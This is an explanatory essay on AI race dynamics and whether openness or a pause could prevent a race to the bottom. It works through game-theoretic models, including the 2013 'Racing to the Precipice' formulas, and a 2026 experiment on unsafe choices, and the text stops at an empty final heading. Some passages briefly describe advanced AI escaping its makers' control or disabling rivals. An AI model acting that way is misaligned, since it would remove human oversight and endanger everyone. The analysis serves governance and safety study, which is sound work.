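# Can openness prevent an AI arms race, and is it wrong to halt AI development?

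## The argument and the terms it depends on

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching a capability first, and so has a reason to spend less on safety. It becomes a race to the bottom when rivals keep cutting safety because each fears that the others will. As of December 2026, the most capable public models, called frontier models, come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind the frontier models.

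Worry about where this competition leads has produced calls to slow or stop AI development, as well as an argument against stopping. The argument is roughly that competition drives developers to race, but a ban would fail because somebody would carry on in secret or in another country. A ban would also be wrong, on this view, because advanced AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents, and people would die waiting for it. The remaining option is openness, because if developers publish their models and show one another what they are doing, nobody has to race out of fear.

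### Four claims

Taken apart, the argument contains four claims:

1. Developers face strong pressure to race.
2. Prohibition cannot work.
3. Halting AI development would cost lives and is therefore wrong.
4. Openness can prevent the race.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The pressure to race may be real even if openness can't relieve it. Whether states could enforce a ban is a separate question from whether they should pass one. The claim about lives also has two parts, one factual and one moral. Delay may well cost lives, but whether that makes it wrong depends on what the delay achieves. If it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill far more people, the deaths alone don't show that delay is wrong.

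The claim that a ban would fail conflicts with the claim that it would lead to deaths by delaying cures, because a ban that nobody obeys delays nothing. Both claims can hold only if a ban is strong enough to delay medicine but too weak to stop the dangerous projects. That might happen if careful companies obeyed and careless ones carried on, but it is a specific prediction and needs its own evidence. Ruling out bans would also leave options other than openness, since governments can license, inspect or agree on a slower pace.

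### Why developers race

Money is the most obvious reason AI companies find it hard to hold back. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the prize at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called it "the trap", because a prize that size makes any restraint very hard. Companies also compete for ambitious researchers, who want to work on the most advanced systems, so a company that falls behind risks losing the people who could help it catch up.

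Governments have a military motive to race. Some strategists believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, could dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how this belief took hold in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first, and President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and his co-authors think that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it to start. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up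 less secure.

Fear of a less careful rival can also keep a developer who cares only about safety in the race, because the rival would get there first if the developer stopped. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

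### Two games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma": everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits the assurance game (or trust dilemma), and the case for openness depends on which of these games developers are playing.

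Take two developers, each of which can be careful or race. The table gives the payoffs, the developer's own first and its rival's second.

| Developer / rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Careful / careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Race / careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Careful / race | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Race / race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In both games, a developer whose rival races gets a payoff of 2 if it races too and 1, the worst payoff, if it is careful, so it races. If the rival is careful, a developer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful, so it still races. In the assurance game those last two payoffs are swapped, so it stays careful.

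Now suppose the developer is unsure what its rival will do, and let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so learning that its rival is careful gives the developer no reason to stop racing. In the assurance game, care is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so care is better once *p* exceeds one half. Looking inside the rival's laboratory can therefore move the developer towards care or towards racing, depending on what it finds.

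Openness can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each player stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. Racing first gains a player 1 point once (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Staying careful is at least as good as racing if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. But each side has to be able to see when the other races, and there have to be later rounds. If one round might end in a decisive lead or in disaster, the threat of future punishment is a much weaker deterrent.

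The other remedy is an enforceable promise not to race. If the penalty for racing is more than 1 point, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Someone then has to detect the racing and impose the penalty. Even making the agreement may be a problem for American companies, because antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause (Felstead, 2026).

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) builds on an apparent exception, a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz that players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each hands its decision to a computer program and the programs can read each other. Each side can then see the rule that will produce the other's move, and the program has to follow that rule, so it works as an enforced promise. A company's published safety policy doesn't bind the company in this way, because the company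 can rewrite it.

### Is it an arms race?

"Arms race" is sometimes meant literally in this field. The Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, warn against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and treat companies racing to build AI under a separate heading, as Conn explained in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017). Most people now use the phrase more loosely, for the whole competition to build advanced AI. The researcher Katja Grace rejects this looser use.

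Grace's 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, begins with the classic arms race, in which two sides both pay for weapons and neither gains on the other, but whichever stops paying loses. One side could at least get ahead and win that race. With AI, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because another, Bob, might sprint less carefully. She also argued that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter a great deal to investors and researchers but hardly at all to anyone else, so calling the competition an arms race makes their private interests seem important to the public.

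Grace had given a numerical example of this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In the ordinary arms race, each player owns ten units, building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Grace then added a 50 percent chance that if anyone builds, everyone loses ten. A lone builder then expects to lose one unit, so it is better not to build if the rival doesn't. If the rival does build, a player expects to lose ten by abstaining and six by building. Each player does best by copying the other, so this is an assurance game.

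The result depends heavily on the odds. With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and she reported in the same essay that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates count against her case if her payoffs are right, but it is unclear why extinction should cost only ten units, the same as being robbed by a rival. If the loss is raised to 100, the threshold drops to about 8 percent. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and she concluded only that it is "very non-obvious" that this is an arms race.

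More formal work divides on the same point. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down alone always hurts and safety falls to the minimum. The formula leaves out disaster, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a distant one. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that the reason for racing is also a reason not to race. A state races only if it believes that superintelligence would overpower every other military. A system that strong might also provoke a war before it was finished, or escape its makers' control, so each state should prefer that nobody builds it.

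Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model how two states' choices to race or pause depend on how much harm they think losing control of AI would do. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they think the harm would be small compared with the value of winning, and both pause, whatever the other does, if they think it would be large enough. At intermediate levels of perceived harm, either each state pauses if it trusts the other to, or the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. How much harm governments expect is hard to observe from outside.

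A developer can also move from one game to the other as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm facing low risk keeps developing whatever its rival does, and a firm facing high risk stops if and only if its rival stops. The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Amodei agreed. That sounds like an assurance game, but it is weak evidence, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint pause, since 3 beats 2, and would then be tempted to cheat.

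Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that people are racing but asks whether their incentives make it wise, since chess masters might play furiously even at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't get anyone out of the race by itself, because in an assurance game the best response to a rival who races is still to race. It does improve the prospect of getting out, since in such a game good evidence that the rival has slowed down would be enough. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, adds that us-versus-them talk gives China an incentive to join in, which is a practical reason to choose terms carefully.

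### Three kinds of openness

People use "openness" for at least three practices, and they do different things to the games above.

**Open weights** are a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. Releasing them spreads capability, but a rival learns little from them about how carefully the developer tested the model or what the developer is training now.

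**Capability transparency** means letting rivals or the public know how advanced a developer's systems are. This can reassure a rival that thought the developer was further ahead, or alarm one that learns it is level or just behind. In a well-known 2013 model of an AI race, knowing more about rivals' progress can raise the risk of disaster.

**Safety transparency** means letting outsiders see a developer's safety methods, test results and incidents. Of the three, it bears most directly on *p*, the chance that the rival is being careful. Its weakness is that the developer usually chooses what to show. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei conceded that this is true of Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights that line. This weakness leads to demands for verification,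 in which outsiders check that a developer or state is doing what it promised.

Even if firms are perfectly honest, timing remains a problem. Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can sustain itself until disaster when firms learn only slowly that a rival has stopped, because whoever stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Faster detection reduces the disadvantage of stopping first, but it also makes waiting for the other firm to stop more attractive. A modest improvement in openness can therefore make an early joint stop harder to sustain, even though a larger improvement makes it easier.

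### Pause, halt and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A halt has no fixed end, and a legal ban is one form of it. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

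An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. If AI would save lives, a twenty-year halt would lose far more of them than a six-month pause, and the number lost to pacing would depend on how much it slows the particular systems that medicine needs. The measures also differ in how hard they are to enforce, and the milder one is not always easier. A large training run during a halt is a violation, but under pacing the same run may be legal, and an inspector has to judge whether the company took enough care over it.

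## A 2013 model in which knowing your rivals raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of an AI race in which knowing more about rivals often makes disaster more likely. This challenges the case for openness, which assumes that developers will rush less if they can see how far along their rivals are. The model concerns capability transparency, meaning that teams may learn how capable their rivals are but can't inspect their rivals' precautions. Economists who model AI races still build on the paper or dispute it.

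### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety level 1 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety level 0.2, which scores 0.3.

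The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model assumes that a disaster hits all teams equally.

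The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution gains a team at most 1 point. If *μ* is 10, two teams are on average more than 3 points apart, so cutting corners rarely changes the winner. If *μ* is 0.5, even the weakest team can take first place by cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it step by step, each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others. They solve the model for three cases that differ in what the teams know.

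### How much safety each team chooses

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper argues that this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all teams are in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. But the team's AI also becomes more dangerous by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, teams choose full safety.

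When each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a strong team can take precautions and still expect to win, while a weak one can't. With two teams, the equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again with a ceiling of 1. A team following this rule scores *ec*/(1 + *e*), so trimming safety by *ε* lifts it past any rival whose capability is higher by up to *ε*(1 + *e*)/*e*. The chance that the rival lies in that band is *ε*(1 + *e*)/(*eμ*), and overtaking such a rival is worth *es*, or *ec*/(1 + *e*), so the expected gain is *εc*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε* times the *c*/*μ* chance that the team would have won anyway, which is also *εc*/*μ*, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. For *n* teams, the rule becomes *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

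When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter, and the result depends on the gap between them, Δ. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the runner-up will cut its safety to win if *es* is greater than Δ. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to do this, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.1 ahead sets its safety at 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

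### The disaster risk in numbers

Averaging over the teams' randomly assigned capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. For two teams that know neither team's capability, it is 1 − *μ*/(2*e*), or zero if *μ* is at least 2*e*. If each team knows only its own capability, it is (1 + *e*)²/(3*μ*²) when *μ* is at least 1 + *e*, and 1 − 2*μ*/(3(1 + *e*)) when *μ* is smaller. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 1 − *μ*/(3*e*) + (*μ* − *e*)³/(3*eμ*²), provided *μ* is at least *e*.

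When *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, ignorant teams choose *s* = 2/2 = 1, so the risk is zero. The risk rises to 4/12, or 33 percent, with private knowledge and to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent, with full disclosure. The table adds two other cases from the same paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
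| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge. The leader's safety under disclosure is Δ/*e*, so halving both *μ* and *e* leaves the risk at 42 percent. Under private knowledge, safety is *c*/(1 + *e*). Halving *μ* halves the typical capability, but 1 + *e* falls only from 2 to 1.5, so teams take fewer precautions. At enmity 0.5, disclosure is safer when *μ* is below 5/3, and private knowledge is safer when *μ* is above it. At enmity 1, disclosure is never safer than private knowledge.

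Compared with private knowledge, disclosure does worst when capability matters a lot. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent under private knowledge and 9.7 percent under disclosure. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. Under disclosure, teams take big risks whenever their capabilities are close, which happens much more often than both being weak.

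The formulas don't fully support the abstract's claim that the more teams know about one another, "the more the danger increases." Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge the exception in the paper and recommend encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Complete ignorance is safest throughout the model, but this isn't much use as policy because no government can stop a laboratory from knowing its own capability.

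### What open weights might do in such a race

With five teams instead of two, at *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk under full disclosure rises from 42 to 67 percent. Five capabilities drawn from the same range tend to be closer together than two, so the average lead shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33, and the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. What the teams know now makes little difference, since the risk is also 67 percent under private knowledge and 60 percent under total ignorance.

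This suggests that open weights could make a race more dangerous. Publishing a strong AI model could bring in competitors who couldn't have built one themselves, and it could help existing competitors catch up. Either change alone raises the risk in the 2013 model. With two teams, lowering *μ* from 2 to 1, which brings them closer together, again gives a risk of 67 percent under disclosure. With five teams and *μ* = 1, the risk is 83 percent.

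But the model doesn't include open release. It assigns each team a random capability at the start, and teams can't share it. Also, not everyone who downloads an AI model becomes a competitor in the race, because running a model costs far less than training its successor. Sharing might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and his co-authors list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to do that. Enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.45 to bring the risk with five teams back down to 42 percent. Whether publishing weights could reduce it that much depends on companies and governments, and can't be worked out from the formulas. Bostrom took up openness directly in a 2017 paper.

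Even within the model, adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. Under private knowledge, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Under disclosure, the same change raises it from 9.7 to 22 percent. So extra competitors do the most harm when all teams can see how close they are to one another, as they roughly can when developers publish both their weights and their test scores.

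In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. They find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points to a model by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel in which players choose how open to be during the race. The 2013 model would need to include that choice before anyone could use it to argue against open weights.

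### When disclosure helps

The 2013 model gives victory to the highest score, however small the margin. A later model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, replaces that rule with odds. It first circulated as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the peer-reviewed version is by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

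exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each team has an even chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives the front-runner a 65 percent chance of winning at *m* = 6 and a 99 percent chance at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the rule approaches the 2013 rule.

Disclosure now has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart cut fewer corners on safety, since the laggard sees little point in it and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are close together cut safety drastically. When leads are decisive, the second effect is larger and secrecy is safer. Disclosure is safer when luck plays a bigger part, because the first effect is then larger. In the example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, with enmity 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6.

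The switch happens because making the race less decisive affects the two situations differently. A lower *m* gives reckless laggards a better chance of winning, which is bad, but it also reduces the benefit of recklessness. Under disclosure, states respond by raising their safety quickly, and even close rivals take fewer risks. A state that doesn't know its rival's position can't tell when the contest is lopsided, so it responds more slowly.

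At exactly those values of enmity and *μ*, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent with or without disclosure. In decisive races, disclosure raises the risk substantially only when *μ* is well above that value, as in the case above where the risk rose from 1.3 to 9.7 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. In contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 sped up the race by showing the US government that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then gave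 it a higher one, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik.

These cases make the mechanism believable, but they are weak evidence for it. The paper offers one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, chosen to illustrate the model. The missile case is also about how many weapons a country built, not how carelessly it built them.

For AI, a lot depends on *m*, how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect it to be low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed, American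 spending on speed grew much faster than spending on safety. If AI follows the same course, disclosure would do the most good early and could become harmful near the end, when governments are most likely to demand it.

### The objection about the sharp cut-off

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models like the 2013 one are pessimistic mostly because of their rule for winning. Suppose two teams with equal resources divide them between safety and capability, and whichever spends more on capability is certain to win. The losing team can then go from certain defeat to certain victory by spending slightly more on capability, a jump the post calls a cliff. The gain is finite and the loss of safety is infinitesimal, so the teams keep outspending each other on capability until little safety is left, even if each would much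 prefer a rival's success to a disaster.

Without the cliff, a team faces a trade-off. Moving resources from safety to capability lowers the chance that its AI is safe by some percentage and raises its chance of winning by another. According to the post, the move is worthwhile only if the first percentage divided by the second is less than the share of expected value that the team would lose if its rival won. If the rival is very cautious, that share can be negative because the rival's victory would be the better outcome, and the team should then spend more on safety.

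The post also considers a team facing a reckless rival, and a reader corrected its arithmetic. Suppose the team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, and that fully matching the rival's recklessness would give it an even chance of winning. Suppose also that its chance of winning rises linearly as its safety falls. By the corrected arithmetic, the team should cut safety only if its chance of winning is below 25 percent, and should stop once it reaches 25 percent. It never fully matches the rival's recklessness, though it would if the smallest edge decided the race.

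The same problem is clearly visible in the 2013 formulas. With two teams, private knowledge and *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − 2/(3(1 + *e*)). As enmity shrinks towards zero, this falls only to 33 percent, even though the teams then barely care who wins. This is because scores bunch together at low enmity, so a team can overtake a large share of possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety, which is worth making even for a trivial prize. Luck in the outcome removes the effect, because a tiny cut then changes the odds of winning only slightly. In the model of Emery-Xu et al., states that don't mind who wins choose full safety.

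The 56 percent in the table's second row, which makes disclosure look good by comparison, comes from the same formula, and some of it is probably due to the cliff. The objection therefore weakens both the case against disclosure and the example in which the 2013 model favours it. A comparison that allows for luck is a better guide, and in the example above, disclosure comes out safer over the range where luck matters most.

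A reader of the post argued that such cliffs mostly don't exist, since nobody knows in advance who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. The record so far supports this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the leading developer's typical frontier release comes one week after a rival's, and no lead of that size has settled the competition. A cliff could still appear at the end of the race if the first system past some threshold can improve itself or disable its rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed an AI of that kind, so evidence from ordinary product launches can't disprove their model.

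Roussel and colleagues get a similar result for states deciding whether to race or pause. Their model also replaces certain victory for the stronger side with a smooth probability of winning, and making the outcome less certain widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. A government has more reason to race if it is sure that superintelligence is within reach.

### One winner, costly safety and a single round

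Lowering enmity in the model partly relaxes the assumption that one winner takes everything, because it makes second place worth more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of a race may overestimate what the winner gains. If they do, real enmity is lower than it seems, and so is the risk in every version of the model where enmity matters.

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors relax this by letting the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. Risk then rises because the loser is usually less capable and more tempted to cut corners. Each state also bears less of the consequences of its own choice, so it leaves more of the safety work to the other. This is a serious concern for open weights, because a developer that has fallen far behind, or someone who never raced at all, can still run a dangerous model.

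In the model, each unit of safety reduces a developer's speed by one unit. Some researchers call this slowdown an "alignment tax", a term *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to safety testing. A test that delays a release by a month puts a developer behind, but it is less clear that work to make a system follow instructions more reliably does, because customers also want that. If the benefits of some safety work make up for the delay, competition won't drive safety to zero, though it may still eliminate work that causes long delays and that buyers can't see. The model can't represent this because it assumes every unit of safety slows a developer by the same amount.

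The race also happens only once. Each team picks a safety level and sticks to it, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond in kind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Firms can race at full speed or keep their technology level with the research.

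Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the danger. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed, and a rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 1. If racing is equivalent to a constant disaster rate below 0.5, firms can't sustain a joint policy of pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either racing or pacing, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, they can still sustain the pacing strategy but not a policy of always racing.

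Secrecy here is the delay between building a model internally and releasing it. During the delay, a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, pacing may survive only if the delay is short. Faster disclosure of internal models can therefore make restraint possible, which is the reverse of the 2013 result. In the 2013 model, a team learned where it stood when it could improve its chances only by cutting safety, whereas here a firm learns that its rival is cheating in time to respond. But racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so disclosure alone doesn't guarantee restraint.

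Repetition can also make things worse. Another reader of the LessWrong post suggested modelling AI development as hundreds of rounds in which each team earns money and influence in proportion to its spending on capability. A team that holds back in one round then has fewer resources in the next. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that being behind makes a state reckless when capabilities are private. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this general kind in an experiment.

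In all these models, somebody other than the developers decides how much information is available. Real developers choose what to disclose, and even a disclosure about safety can reveal capability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, since advanced projects find such dangers more often, and a rival may respond by speeding up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often.

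In this model, rewarding laboratories for warnings can make their rivals accelerate more often. Over a certain range, doubling the total benefit a laboratory gets from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so accelerations become four times as common. If a laboratory's only gain from warning is protection against an accident that would hurt it too, warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident, because the laboratory warns only when the protection outweighs the added danger. A laboratory that outsiders also reward may warn even when the added danger is greater. Ding finds that offering a confidential channel to a narrower group of defenders alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes a rival accelerate.

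## A 2026 experiment on who cuts safety in a race

The 2013 model and its successors assume that every team works out its best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave in a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

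### The game

Each participant played against a randomly chosen, anonymous competitor. Both acted as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, they simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

Players also earned tokens each round, with 100 tokens worth £2. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 token, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 tokens more than choosing Safe, whatever the other player did.

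The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. Whoever had gone further won 100 tokens, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. At the 60 percent level, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Losers always kept their round earnings, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

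After each round, players could see both companies' latest choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. This gave them both capability transparency and safety transparency, and the information was always accurate.

### The planned comparisons

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and people's taste for risk to affect their choices.

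The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at the 60 percent level and 56.4 percent of the time at the 90 percent level. Before the race, the researchers had measured each participant's willingness to take risks by having them pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 tokens to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble didn't predict how often people played Unsafe.

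The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Participants in this treatment chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other two treatments is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons), and there are reasons to doubt it. The test treats the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The paper's regressions allow for this and show no clear difference between treatments. The researchers also ran the treatments at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent treatment but 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment.

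### Copying and falling behind

The analyses of rivals and race position are exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned them in advance. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a participant would also play it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this result becomes borderline once the analysis includes the opponent's moves.

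Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the same data with a different method. Both original researchers were on the team, so this is a check on the analysis, not an independent replication. The opponent's previous move was again the strongest predictor, with 48 percent of the predictive weight, compared with 14 percent for the gap in progress. However, the model predicted individual choices only slightly better than guessing.

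Some of this apparent copying may come from differences between pairs. If some pairs are more reckless than others, one player's move will predict the other's even without influencing it. When Fernández Domingos and Han gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the opponent's move fell by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was statistically significant only when the regression also included the participant's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that estimates one effect of position across all situations finds no clear effect,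 and its estimate is in the opposite direction from what the title suggests.

Position in the race wasn't random either, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe. Pham and colleagues report that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Comparing leaders with laggards therefore partly compares reckless people with careful ones.

The rules offer a simpler explanation for the risk-taking than the fear of falling behind that the researchers suggest. Participants who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 tokens a round by playing Unsafe, with no risk of a setback, so they had good reason to choose it even if they felt no fear. Leaders, by contrast, had more than 100 tokens to protect.

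Other research supports the general idea that people who are behind take more risks. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk both when the researchers ranked them and when they competed in a tournament. Among students, only the tournament had an effect. People who compete for a living may therefore respond more strongly to their position than Prolific users.

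### How unsafe play can spread

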